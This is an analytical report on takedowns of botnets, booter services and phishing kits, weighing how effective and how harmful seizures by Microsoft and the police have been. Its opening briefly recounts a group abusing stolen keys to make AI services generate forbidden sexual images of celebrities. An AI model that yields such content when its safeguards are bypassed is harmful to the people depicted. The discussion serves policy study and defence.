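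Companies can compel some evidence through civil discovery. In December 2024, Microsoft sued Storm-2139, a group that used stolen access keys to make AI services produce forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court unsealed the case in January. By the end of February, Microsoft had identified about a dozen people using records obtained through the lawsuit and data from its sinkholes, and had named four developers as defendants. It then passed its findings to the FBI, Europol and others.

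In two cases, the civil seizure came first and did not prevent a criminal case. Microsoft identified the suspected leader of RaccoonO365 partly because the group accidentally revealed a secret cryptocurrency wallet. It referred that person to international law enforcement when it announced the seizure in September 2025, and arrests linked to the service followed in Nigeria in December. Microsoft also reports that in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group behind Fake ONNX, the service that misused LF Projects' trademark, to two to three years in prison, 15 months after the seizure of the service's 240 domains.

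An early civil seizure could still spoil an investigation. In the Avalanche case, prosecutors told the judge that operators who knew what was coming could rebuild their command servers and change how their malware communicated with little time or effort. A company's seizure gives them that warning. If police are reading an operator's chats, as the FBI did with Avalanche, the operator can abandon those accounts the same day. Police seldom announce failed investigations, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

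The usual remedy is for the company to check with the police before it files. That protects the investigation but slows the company down, and victims remain exposed in the meantime. Gootloader, which spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites, infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses between 2018 and its takedown in November 2026. Attackers used it in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. The Dutch police (Politie) explain in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that it stayed out of reach for a long time because its methods were complex and its operators kept developing them. A civil order might not have stopped it sooner, since many of the websites belonged to innocent people. Police and their partners had to clean 681 of the sites.

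The government can also avoid the conflict by filing its own civil suit. Prosecutors can then cut the command channel while the criminal investigation continues, and they know what a seizure would expose. One federal court observed that the government often uses the fraud law this way during a long criminal investigation. But prosecutors do not always use this power early. The law was already in force when the Coreflood botnet appeared, and they first used it against Coreflood nearly ten years later.

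## Do seizures keep malware down?

Police took down StealC's servers in June 2026 and had to dismantle more in November. A quick seizure achieves little if the operator is back the next day, so researchers have to look at what happens afterwards.

### What to measure

Announcements usually give the number of domains seized, which is the easiest figure to collect and the least informative. A domain costs a few dollars, and the number a defender has to seize depends on how the malware works, not on how much harm it does. Microsoft blocked more than six million domain names to disrupt Necurs, most of them presumably never registered, but seized only one website domain from Fox Tempest.

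The figure also leaves out whatever the defenders missed. In March 2026, Microsoft and police seized 330 domains from Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service. Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* reports that a list of domains linked to the service, with 25,206 entries, went out to national computer emergency teams the same day. The list went back to 2023, so many of its domains had probably fallen out of use. Neither number measures what share of the working service went offline.

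For a botnet, a better measure is how many infected machines the operator can still reach, but defenders can't see this directly. A sinkhole counts machines that have been cut off from the operator. If the count falls, owners may have cleaned their machines, or the operator may have regained control of them, as Kimwolf's operators did by replacing their domains.

Attack volume is closer to the harm to victims, but it also changes with the season and with what other criminals do. Rebuild time, from the seizure until the service works again, is easier to observe, but a service can come back online without its customers. Prices and trust in the criminal market would show whether customers have returned. These are the hardest to measure because the people who know them have reasons to lie.

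### Forty-eight attack services seized in one day

The most thorough study of a seizure is about booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks from a few dollars a month. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, followed two waves of police action. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and police arrested seven people. On 5 May 2023, the authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December. Britain's National Crime Agency also ran fake booters that let visitors register and then warned them that buying attacks is illegal.

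The researchers had unusually good data because some of them had worked with the police beforehand, testing and ranking booters every week. The seized domains redirected to a page the researchers hosted, so they could count the visitors who still came. They estimated visits to other booters from commercial web statistics, took attack figures from four sources covering two years, and collected 1,704 forum posts and about 34,000 Telegram messages.

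Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used nearly the same domain name with a different ending. All 11 booters in the second wave came back. The median return took 42 hours, though some took about an hour. Operators seemed to get faster at the technical work. The median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours after the first wave to two after the second, although the samples are too small for a reliable statistical test.

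After the first wave, the returned sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had before it. Traffic to them fell by another 70% after the second wave but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues think this reflects a smaller, more committed group of users.

They measured the effect on attacks by modelling the weekly number in each source, with terms for the long-term trend, the season and each wave of seizures. The table shows the results for the first wave. Its last column converts the model's coefficients into percentages, assuming the model has the usual logarithmic form.

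| Source | What it records | Weekly attacks before and after | Fall estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | Attempts to misuse a network of decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot | The same, on a separate network of decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT | Alerts from a security company's customers, UDP attacks only | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own counters | Attacks that booters claim to have carried out | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

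Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%. It was statistically significant in all four sources for attacks that use UDP, a protocol that lets attackers bounce traffic off other people's servers. Booters rely heavily on this method. Attacks that use TCP, the other main protocol, did not fall significantly.

The effect lasted about six weeks at most, and even that may overstate it, because attacks often dip around Christmas. In two of the four sources, attacks had also fallen significantly during the same weeks a year earlier, when there was no comparable seizure. The second wave had no significant effect in any source.

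Attacks recovered even though the booters that returned had lost most of their visitors. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and small new ones opened. Customers still wanted attacks and could buy them elsewhere.

The second wave looks like a complete failure partly because nine of the 11 booters it targeted had already come back once. Most of the operators who were willing to give up had presumably done so in December. A later wave against the same services will always hit the most determined operators.

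### From booters to malware

The police combined these seizures with arrests, warnings and decoy sites. A civil order redirects a domain in the same way, so operators should take about as long to rebuild, but a company can't threaten them with arrest. If the arrests frightened some operators into leaving, a civil seizure alone would probably drive out fewer.

Malware also differs from a booter in how it reconnects after a seizure. A booter's owner can announce a new address on Telegram, and customers will follow. An infected computer checks only the channels programmed into the malware, so an operator who loses them all at once may lose the botnet for good. If one fallback survives, though, the computers return automatically, whereas a booter's customers may be deterred by the police or switch to a competitor. The booter results therefore apply best to password stealers and phishing kits,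 whose owners also depend on paying customers.

### Earlier studies

Police seized 15 booter domains in December 2018. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the effect in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic records from two internet providers and a large exchange point, where networks connect to each other. To learn what booter attacks look like, they bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at their own network.

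After the seizure, much less traffic flowed to the servers that attackers use to amplify their attacks. At the exchange, traffic to one type of server fell to 22.5% of its earlier level over 30 days. But neither the attack traffic that reached victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. One seized booter was busy again within three days on a domain it had registered six months earlier, and customers' old passwords still worked. Kopp and colleagues argue that seizing a website leaves the amplifying servers online for anyone else to use. Vu and colleagues cite another study of the same seizure, which found that attacks recorded by decoy servers fell for a few weeks. Whether a seizure seems to have worked can therefore depend on what is measured.

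The most relevant study of civil orders is an older one, *Beheading Hydras* (2013), in which Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues examined three of Microsoft's court-ordered takedowns: Kelihos in 2011, and a Zeus botnet and the domain 3322.org in 2012. They started with the domains in the court papers and used a provider's records of DNS lookups to find other domains that had recently pointed to the same servers. They treated a domain as suspicious if known malware contacted it or it had a poor reputation score, and compared how often computers looked up the suspicious domains.

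For Kelihos, lookups of the listed domains stopped on the day of the takedown, and lookups of most related malware domains soon stopped too. But Kelihos could also communicate peer to peer, and new versions appeared soon afterwards. In the Zeus case, domains with a poor reputation received about four times as many lookups as the domains on the court's list. For 3322.org, domains with known links to malware received about 14 times as many lookups as the ones Microsoft had redirected. Some of these extra domains may have been harmless, since nobody had a complete list of each botnet's domains to check against. But the gap for 3322.org is large enough to suggest that Microsoft missed a lot.

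Nadji and colleagues also tested malware from 45 botnets active in April 2013 by simulating the loss of its servers. They concluded that defenders could probably stop 42 of the botnets by acting against domains alone, because only three had a domain generation algorithm or a peer-to-peer fallback. This prediction came from laboratory tests and predates malware that stores pointers to its servers on blockchains. The result still suggests that some early takedowns failed because defenders had incomplete lists of domains, which better research could fix.

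Practitioners were more pessimistic. Lemos (2013) reported in *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says* that Kelihos, Citadel and Zeus had each recovered after a takedown. Manos Antonakakis, who had worked on *Beheading Hydras*, led a discussion that USENIX announced in *Revisiting Takedowns* (2014). The announcement states that only a handful of takedowns could be objectively evaluated and judged a success.

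In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products to follow three kinds of malware after police action in late 2015. They took one day's records each week for a year.

Dridex, which steals bank logins, grew while police were sinkholing its domains. It used more servers, in up to 35 countries, and kept growing until about the end of February 2016. Dorkbot, a worm, dropped sharply and then continued much as before. Upatre, a program that installs other malware, declined for several weeks after police in Moscow arrested people behind Dyre, a bank-login stealer that Upatre often delivered. The following April, Upatre began using large numbers of computer-generated .ru domains.

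The records show how malware reached new victims, but not whether operators could still control machines they had already infected. For example, police may have sinkholed Dridex's command domains while its separate download servers kept working. Ife and colleagues therefore don't claim that the police caused any of these changes. They also describe a 2015 study by Edwards and colleagues, which measured spam from internet providers after many takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and the effects of those that included a seizure seemed to last longest. Spam and booter attacks are different markets, yet the figure in both studies was about six weeks.

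### Trickbot and Emotet

Trickbot began as a program for stealing bank logins, and ransomware gangs later used it to get into networks. The US Treasury has said Trickbot evolved from Dyre, so the Moscow arrests did not end that line of malware.

In October 2020, shortly before the US election, Microsoft announced a court order against Trickbot's servers. It feared ransomware attacks on election systems. About a week later, Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including nearly all the servers Trickbot's operators had added since the disruption began. The US military's Cyber Command had reportedly attacked the botnet separately a few weeks earlier.

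Removing 94% of Trickbot's known servers disrupted it for a few months at most. The operators kept enough infected machines to continue, and by February 2021 the security company Check Point ranked Trickbot as the most common malware it saw. The group abandoned Trickbot in early 2022, when it had newer tools and security products had become good at detecting Trickbot.

Trickbot rose to the top of that ranking partly because police had just removed the previous leader, Emotet. Emotet spread by email, and its operators sold access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers, so that infected computers connected to police-controlled servers instead. German police then used this connection to send the computers a new version of Emotet that uninstalled itself on 25 April.

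The Emotet takedown was more complete than a domain seizure. It cut off the operators and removed the malware from many victims' computers. Emotet did not return for nearly ten months.

On 14 November 2021, researchers at the German security company G DATA saw computers infected with Trickbot installing a new version of Emotet. Trickbot supplied new victims, so Emotet's operators didn't need their old ones back. Over the next four months, the network company Lumen counted about 130,000 computers infected with the new Emotet. The US Justice Department had counted more than 1.6 million in roughly the ten months before the takedown. The two counts used different methods and covered different periods, but the new botnet was probably much smaller at first.

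If Trickbot had not survived in 2020, Emotet's operators would have needed another way to restart. Microsoft's recent practice of targeting connected services together, as with Amadey and StealC, could make it harder for operators to use one service to restart another.

### Lumma Stealer

Lumma's developer rented out a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. In May 2025, Microsoft used a court order to seize or block about 2,300 domains, after finding the program on about 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. The US Justice Department took over the panels that Lumma's customers used to log in, and police in Europe and Japan helped.

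Microsoft's investigators were then removing Lumma's replacement domains within a day, but Trend Micro, which tracks attacks on its own customers, reported that the number of accounts Lumma targeted returned to normal between June and July. Lumma's operators had also moved much of their infrastructure from Cloudflare, an American company that cooperates with court orders, to other providers, including a Russian one.

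A much sharper fall came in September 2025, apparently without court or police action. Someone published the names and personal details of people alleged to run Lumma, and the operators lost control of their Telegram accounts. Trend Micro saw activity drop and customers discuss moving to rival stealers, mainly Vidar and StealC. Activity began to rise again in late October.

Customers of a criminal service have to trust its operators with their money and secrecy. Exposing Lumma's operators seems to have damaged that trust more than the seizure of 2,300 domains did. But the seizure may have weakened Lumma's reputation first, so the two effects are hard to separate.

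### Tycoon 2FA

Tycoon 2FA sold criminals access to fake login pages that passed a victim's password and one-time code to the real site. The service then stole the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, so the criminal could enter the account without a code. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* reports that Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked in mid-2025.

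The seizure of the 330 domains became public on 4 March 2026. Police in six countries took part, and Cloudflare removed infrastructure that a US court could not reach. Trend Micro, which had supplied intelligence, expected this kind of coordination to make rebuilding harder, at least in the short to medium term.

Several security companies then published their own, conflicting figures. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that daily activity fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then returned to normal. The operators began to recover on the day of the announcement. Some of the domains they used that week dated from 2025, so the seizure probably missed them.

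Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) gives a longer series. Okta, which runs login systems for companies, counted these phishing attempts against customers who use Microsoft accounts:

| Period | Attempts |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 11,199 |
| August 2025 | 5,982 |
| The month before the seizure | 885 |
| The rest of March 2026 | 1,470 |
| April 2026 | 631 |

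Attempts had fallen by 92% before anybody seized a domain, so comparing April with the previous July would wrongly credit the seizure with that decline. Compared with the month before the seizure, attempts first rose by two-thirds and then fell by 29%. With numbers this small, a few large campaigns could account for either change.

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) disputes that Tycoon fully recovered. A year earlier, Tycoon had accounted for 89% of the phishing-service activity that Barracuda saw. After the seizure, it fell behind two rivals, Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy. However, SecurityWeek reports that Barracuda's count of attacks using the four main kits, including Tycoon, rose from about 20 million to more than 23 million.

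These accounts can all be correct. CrowdStrike mostly describes the first days, when Tycoon's existing customers were still running campaigns, while Barracuda looked at the market several weeks later. Each company also has data only from its own customers and sells protection against the threat it is measuring. Together, the figures suggest that the seizure hurt Tycoon's business without reducing phishing.

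Use of Tycoon's code continued after the seizure partly because many customers had their own copies. Barracuda found modified versions still in use on servers that customers ran themselves, and rival kits had adopted some of Tycoon's features. Stolen session cookies could also remain valid after the seizure, leaving criminals inside accounts they had already entered.

The operators, or customers with the original code, adapted quickly. Twenty days after the seizure, Abnormal AI found a new installation on recently registered Russian infrastructure. Its developers had moved a component from Cloudflare to another content delivery network, apparently because Cloudflare had helped with the takedown. Okta saw four new hosting providers within two days. Another phishing kit, Outsider, similarly produced 700 new pages after a Google-led operation against it, according to *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives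 Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Do repeated seizures wear operators down?

One view is that seizures mostly teach operators to build stronger systems. Dittrich described an escalating arms race as early as 2012, in *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet*, and later cases support him. Glupteba came back with more wallets and servers after Google's lawsuit. Booter owners set up new sites faster and used American registrars less, with US registrations falling from 88% of domains in the first wave to 69% in the second. Lumma and Tycoon both reduced their use of Cloudflare. These changes make future American court orders less useful.

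Microsoft takes the opposite view, arguing that steady pressure stops any one service from dominating and makes crime riskier and more expensive. It reports that RedVDS, which rented virtual computers, lost more than 95% of its infrastructure after the January 2026 seizure. Tycoon's operator also refused to sell to Microsoft's undercover investigators unless somebody he trusted vouched for them. Such a requirement also turns away some real customers.

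The booter study partly supports Microsoft's view. Nearly half of the booters in the first wave never returned, and some owners wrote on Telegram that the business had become too risky. One offered to sell his source code, and another looked for work as a programmer. Forum users were also less likely than five years earlier to believe that booters were legal or that police ignored them.

Higher costs should eventually lead to higher prices or fewer attacks. None of the studies described here tracks prices before and after a seizure, and the attacks came back. Microsoft itself says that customers of disrupted services often moved to alternatives such as Tycoon, which Microsoft then had to seize as well.

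Both views are probably right, because seizures drive out the less committed operators and train the ones who stay. For victims, the total number of attacks matters more, and on that the evidence favours the pessimists. If a seizure cuts attacks by 30% for six weeks, one seizure a year would prevent about 3.5% of the year's attacks, and it would take about nine to keep attacks down all year. The second wave against booters suggests that later seizures would achieve less, and Operation Endgame's rounds have been at least five months apart.

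A short reduction can still be useful. Police often time operations against booters for Christmas, when attacks on online games peak, and Microsoft timed its Trickbot case for an election. A six-week reduction may be enough in such cases.

### Why some seizures last

A complete seizure matters most for botnets. Microsoft removed Rustock's American command servers all at once, Dutch police helped dismantle the command structure outside the United States, and the botnet does not seem to have recovered. Kelihos, which had a peer-to-peer fallback, came back. Conficker's author sent no known instructions after April 2009, but registries had to keep blocking its domain names to prevent new ones from getting through.

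It also matters whether defenders remove the malware from infected computers. Emotet was offline for much longer than Trickbot or Lumma, and it was the only one of the three whose malware the police removed on a large scale. If the malware stays, anyone who can restore a channel to the infected computers can use them again. Removal is less useful against a phishing kit, because the criminals' lasting gains are stolen passwords and cookies, so companies have to end the stolen sessions and reset the passwords.

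Services that sell to other criminals are the hardest to keep down. Their customers can switch to a competitor within days, and their code may already be on many servers not listed in any seizure order. Arresting the developers may help, but it doesn't stop customers from using the copies they have. Seizing such a service can ruin its owner's business without reducing the number of attacks on victims.

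## What harm can these seizures do, and who checks them?

A seizure that reduces attacks for only a few weeks is worth it only if it does very little harm. Some of Microsoft's seizures have done a lot of harm. They have cut off innocent customers, taken over other defenders' sinkholes and led to a businessman being sued over a botnet he did not control. A judge had approved each order after hearing only Microsoft's side.

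### No-IP's five million names

The Nevada company Vitalwerks runs No-IP, a dynamic DNS service. The address of a home internet connection often changes, so No-IP gives each customer a fixed name, such as example.no-ip.org, that always leads to the current address. People use it to reach a home server or security camera while they are out. The operators of two botnets also used it to keep track of infected computers.

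In June 2014, Microsoft secretly sued Vitalwerks, which runs No-IP, in a federal court in Nevada. Krebs on Security (2014) reported more than 7.4 million infections linked to the malware in the case. The judge ordered registries to point 23 of No-IP's most popular domains at Microsoft's name servers. Most names under those domains belonged to ordinary customers, so Microsoft promised to block the malicious ones and pass the rest on to No-IP.

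The order took effect on 30 June, and Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), nearly five million names stopped working, which cut off 1.8 million customers. No-IP says Microsoft had listed 22,000 names as malicious, while EFF puts the figure at about 18,000. On either count, more than 99.5% of the names that failed were not on Microsoft's list.

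The same plan had worked in 2012, when Microsoft took over 3322.org, a Chinese domain with 70,000 malicious subdomains. *Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015), a legal study of Microsoft's early cases, reports that Microsoft blocked 609 million connections in 16 days and let almost 35 million valid requests through. That is about 40 million a day, while No-IP normally handled billions of queries a day. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that success with 3322.org was weak evidence that the plan would work for No-IP.

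No-IP (2014) later described what happened to some of its customers. A graduate student's phone game stopped working just after Apple published it, and angry users gave it bad reviews. Another customer could no longer check on his ageing father by camera. No-IP chose these examples for a press release, so they may be worse than average.

Microsoft announced on the morning of 1 July that it had fixed the problem, but No-IP says this was false. On 2 July, after hearing from No-IP's lawyers, Microsoft agreed to return the domains without waiting for the judge. No-IP had all of them by 3 July, and service returned to normal within another day. Microsoft apologised and blamed a "technical error", according to eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*. In the settlement a week later, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved with the malware.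 Neither company seems to have announced any compensation for customers.

No-IP says an email to its abuse team would have been enough, and only a fraction of the 22,000 names were still active. Kaspersky wrote that many earlier reports had pointed out the abuse and that No-IP had apparently done little about it. Both accounts could be true if No-IP removed the names people reported and criminals registered more.

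EFF accepts that Microsoft may have needed to keep the suit secret from the botnets' operators, but sees no reason to have kept it secret from No-IP. In Lawfare in 2023, Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft and the lawyer George Ramsey wrote that Microsoft could not warn No-IP because the provider "seemed to have crossed the line into complicit action". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the settlement. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey also called the outage an important lesson that had changed how Microsoft plans its operations.

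### The owner of cz.cc

Microsoft first named a defendant in a botnet case in September 2011. Dominique Piatti's Czech company, dotFREE Group, offered subdomains under cz.cc, and the operators of the Kelihos botnet used some of them. Microsoft's complaint alleged that Piatti and the company knew about the malicious activity, assisted it and benefited from it. Piatti received the court papers only after the takedown on 26 September.

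A month later, Microsoft (2011) announced that it was dropping the case against Piatti and the company. Piatti had volunteered evidence, and Microsoft now believed that neither had controlled the botnet's subdomains. In return, both agreed to delete the malicious subdomains or hand them over, and to help develop ways of preventing abuse. Microsoft might have learned this by asking them first, though a guilty provider could have used the warning to move the botnet.

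In the Kelihos, 3322.org and No-IP cases, Microsoft also argued that the provider had been negligent. In the No-IP case, it claimed that a free service must collect every user's real name, address and telephone number and publish them in a public database. EFF called this theory dangerous and said it would condemn nearly every free network service. No judge ruled on negligence after hearing both sides, because all three providers settled within about five weeks. A provider has a strong reason to settle when the other side already controls its domains.

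### Borrowed intelligence in the Zeus case

In March 2012, Microsoft and two financial industry groups obtained a court order against botnets built with Zeus and related programs that steal bank logins. The court papers listed nicknames, email addresses and chat accounts of the people Microsoft suspected. In *Critical analysis of Microsoft Operation B71* (2012), the Dutch security firm Fox-IT reported that some entries had the same details, in the same order, as information it had shared on a closed mailing list. Members of that list needed permission to reuse information.

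Fox-IT says several suspects opened new accounts on the day of the announcement, which made them harder to track. It believed the case had damaged large police investigations in the United States, Europe and Asia. Fox-IT did not name the investigations, so outsiders cannot check the extent of the damage.

Richard Boscovich, who led the case for Microsoft, answered the critics in an interview with Krebs on Security (2012). He said Microsoft's partners had assured it that the information was their own or that researchers shared it freely, and that Microsoft had no way of knowing what the police were investigating. He also said he could not consult the whole security community, because a judge might ask why an operation that 30 or 40 people knew about had to be kept secret from the defendants.

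The judge wants proof that the plan is secret, but that secrecy excludes the people best placed to correct the evidence. Fox-IT found old, expired and legitimate domains on Microsoft's list, as well as sinkholes that belonged to security companies. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Can Incur Collateral Damage* quotes a researcher at another firm who had lost sinkholes and spent two weeks trying to reach Microsoft. Boscovich acknowledged that a few legitimate sites went down for up to about three hours, but said criminals had hacked them without their owners noticing.

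### A quarter of the Citadel domains

The same thing happened on a larger scale in June 2013, when Microsoft seized about 4,000 domains belonging to Citadel, another family of malware that stole bank logins. The Swiss researcher behind the malware-tracking site abuse.ch estimated that nearly 1,000 of them already led to researchers' sinkholes. More than 300 of those domains were abuse.ch's own. The site had been passing the addresses of infected computers to Shadowserver, which warned the networks they were on, and the seizure cut off that data.

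According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust*, the researcher had set up a registry after the Zeus case that showed which domains were already sinkholes. Microsoft seized those domains anyway. iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel* reports that Boscovich promised to share Microsoft's sinkhole data with researchers and to coordinate better. The infected computers were still contacting a sinkhole, so the harm depended on how quickly Microsoft shared the data it collected.

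Microsoft called the operation very successful and estimated that it had freed at least two million computers from criminals' control. But by the researcher's figures, about a quarter of the seizures freed no computers, because those domains were already out of criminals' control.

By 2020, Microsoft had changed its approach. The order against Necurs exempted domains that belonged to legitimate security researchers, according to Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet*. The order also let Shadowserver and another non-profit register the botnet's future domain names for research.

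### What infected people never agreed to

An infected PC sends a sinkhole whatever it would have sent the criminals. According to a sworn statement given to the judge in the Zeus case, Microsoft's computers would record only internet addresses and break off the connection before any content arrived. Fox-IT tested this and found that the servers accepted whole messages, which could include passwords the malware had just stolen.

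The order barred Microsoft from looking at the content. Boscovich (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Richard Domingues Boscovich* that Microsoft never looks at what infected computers send and uses only their addresses. This may well be true, since a server can receive a password without anybody reading it, but the passwords' owners had to take Microsoft's word for it.

The Citadel order went further and let Microsoft send a file to infected PCs that contacted its server. The file stopped the malware and unblocked antivirus websites. If a PC was still infected two weeks later, Microsoft could lock its browser onto a clean-up page for 20 minutes. If that failed too, Microsoft could repeat this every five hours, one day a week, for as long as it thought necessary. The judge found these measures consistent with the Windows licence.

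The government had accepted tighter limits against Coreflood two years earlier. It could record only an infected computer's address, the network port and the time, and it removed the malware only with the owner's consent. Hiller suggests that people may prefer a company to the government when someone has to access their computers. But the US Constitution limits searches by the government, not by Microsoft, so more of the limits on Microsoft have to come from the court order.

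The researcher at abuse.ch argued that changing a computer's settings without consent is illegal in most countries, but gave no examples. Hiller replies that Microsoft had a court's approval. That answers the objection in the United States but does not settle it in Germany, which had more Citadel infections than any other country. Microsoft said the order covered computers anywhere that contacted a command server in the United States, and that it left servers elsewhere to national response teams.

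American judges have acknowledged limits to their power. In the Zeus case, the judge ordered American registries to act but only "respectfully" requested that foreign ones do the same. Even so, a judge in Virginia could take domains from Piatti in the Czech Republic and from the owner of 3322.org in China, because American organisations ran the registries. The two owners' customers may never have dealt with the United States.

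### Can a judge test one side's evidence?

Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti argued in 2021 that courts should stop approving these takedowns. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey quote and answer them in Lawfare. One objection is that judges lack the technical knowledge to tell whether an unopposed order is narrow enough. Microsoft's side replies that judges handle patents on cancer drugs and artificial intelligence every day, and that they question lawyers and witnesses before they sign. But in a patent case, a second company normally has its own experts looking for mistakes in the first company's evidence.

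Some judges question or limit these orders. In the Rustock case, Microsoft applied for an order on 9 February 2011, and the judge asked what law allowed one against companies that were not defendants. Microsoft answered on 1 March and got its order on 9 March. The judge also added a handwritten reminder that everyone must strictly follow the rules on seizing counterfeit goods. In the Zeus case, the order required Microsoft to pay registries for their technical help and told the registries to interfere with normal operations as little as possible.

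These questions concerned the law and the burden on registries. A careful judge can spot a weak legal argument, but is unlikely to notice that a listed domain is somebody's sinkhole or that a server is too small for its traffic. EFF points out that Microsoft's papers in the No-IP case left open whether the 23 domains had any innocent subdomains. No-IP could easily have corrected that.

Dittrich (2012), in *Thoughts on the Microsoft's "Operation b71" (Zeus botnet civil legal action)*, compares the court papers to what medical researchers give an ethics board. Both have to explain who is suffering harm, what the plan is and why the risk is justified. Dittrich discloses having given sworn statements for Microsoft in two earlier cases. The comparison is fair in one respect, since an ethics board also hears mainly from the applicant, but the board's members usually include people who know the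 field.

Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say that Microsoft now has trusted outsiders check its evidence and technical plans, and consults governments and other companies before it files. These steps probably prevent more mistakes than the judge does, but they are voluntary, and Microsoft chooses the outsiders.

Lubin and Marinotti also call the security deposits "absurdly low". Microsoft usually posts $50,000 to $250,000, which Hogan-Burney and Ramsey consider ample when only criminals use the infrastructure. The deposit matters most when others use it too. If No-IP's 1.8 million customers had shared $250,000, each would have received about 14 cents. They probably could not have claimed even that, because the deposit protects parties to the case, which they were not.

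Few defendants come forward. Two who did, Piatti and Andrey Sabelnikov, settled. Sabelnikov is a Russian programmer whom Microsoft added to the Kelihos case in January 2012. In the Waledac case, the owner of one seized domain said that someone else had been running it. Microsoft bought the domain and helped clean the owner's computer. Innocent people can make their case this way, but usually only after the seizure, and to Microsoft before they reach a judge.

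Microsoft's other reply is that delay hurts people too. Boscovich compared his team to emergency doctors who stop the bleeding before the surgeon arrives. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say that the international institutions Lubin and Marinotti want would take years to build, while victims lose money every day. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one for skipping a few days of tests on the servers that were about to carry No-IP's traffic.

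### A company with its own interests

Boscovich told Krebs that Microsoft benefits from these cases and also wants to protect people, and the two often go together. The Bamital botnet produced about three million false ad clicks a day and cost Microsoft millions of dollars. Stopping it helped both Microsoft's advertising business and the owners of infected PCs.

Critics have compared Microsoft to a sheriff and to the Pinkerton agency, which American banks and railways hired to chase train robbers. Dittrich, in *Response to “How Microsoft Appointed Itself Sheriff of the Internet” (Part 1)*, rejects both comparisons because Microsoft asks a court for a civil remedy instead of enforcing criminal law or taking revenge itself. Hiller thinks a closer match is the "private attorney general", an American term for someone who sues in the public interest when the state lacks the means. But Microsoft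 is itself the kind of powerful company that private attorneys general usually sue.

Seizures are a worry when Microsoft's interests differ from the public's. In May 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published code that exploited flaws Microsoft had not yet fixed, and attackers used some of it. The Next Web's *Microsoft threatens security researcher Nightmare Eclipse* reports that Microsoft responded by saying its Digital Crimes Unit would "continue bringing cases against these actors and those that enable their criminal activity". Windows Central's *They will ruin my life* says many researchers took this as a threat against people who publish flaws. The statement could also have meant only the attackers, and neither article mentions a seizure. But the unit decides which criminals to sue, and it works for a company that researchers regularly embarrass.

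### Checks when no judge is involved

Voluntary blocking avoids some of these problems and has fewer formal safeguards.

| | Civil court order | Voluntary blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge who has heard one side | Each registry, registrar or hosting company |
| Evidence | Sworn statements | Whatever the provider accepts |
| Can the provider refuse? | Only by challenging the order | Yes |
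| Notice to the owner | Required, usually after the seizure | Depends on the provider |
| Public record | Yes, once the judge unseals the case | Usually none |
| Security deposit | Normally | None |

Public court records have helped outsiders check these seizures. Fox-IT used a published court document to show that Microsoft's sinkhole did not work as Microsoft had promised. It also found the legitimate Dutch domains by reading the list attached to the order. Outsiders could not review the decisions of the Conficker Working Group or a trust group in this way.

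The main safeguard in voluntary blocking is that a provider can refuse a request. It also knows its customers, and No-IP could have removed individual names without affecting the other five million. But a registrar earns only a few dollars a year from a typical domain, so suspending it may cost less than investigating the complaint. A provider that profits from criminals has an incentive to keep serving them.

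Microsoft's copyright notices fall between court orders and voluntary takedowns. After its court case against Lumma, Microsoft moved the malware into its copyright programme, so a judge no longer has to approve each removal. The risk of liability makes it harder for a host to refuse than in a purely voluntary system. An innocent customer may have to wait ten business days, much longer than No-IP's outage.

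### The price of faster or broader orders

Some checks take almost no time. Software could have compared Microsoft's Citadel list with the researcher's registry before the list was filed, and a faster order could still include that check. Other checks take days or weeks because someone has to ask a provider about its customers, find out whether the police are watching a suspect, or test a server under a realistic load. The Rustock judge's legal question added about a month, compared with the one day the judge in the Amadey and StealC case needed.

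If judges approved orders faster, these slower checks would probably be dropped first. Microsoft could still do them while preparing its case, as it now says it does, but a judge would have less time to find out whether it had.

Mistakes in broader orders do more harm. A mistaken order for a single domain can harm one wrongly accused owner, while an order for a shared domain can cut off millions of people. If a court approves general criteria in advance instead of a list of domains, an error in the criteria can affect every later seizure until somebody notices. The researchers in the Citadel case noticed within days because they were watching their own domains, but the owner of a small website might take much longer.

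If seizures became faster, reversing them would need to become faster too. No-IP had lawyers, many angry customers and a well-known opponent that wanted the bad publicity to stop, but the company still took three days to get all its domains back. Some customers waited another day while lookup servers around the world updated their records.

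## What do AI-run attacks look like at the end of 2026?

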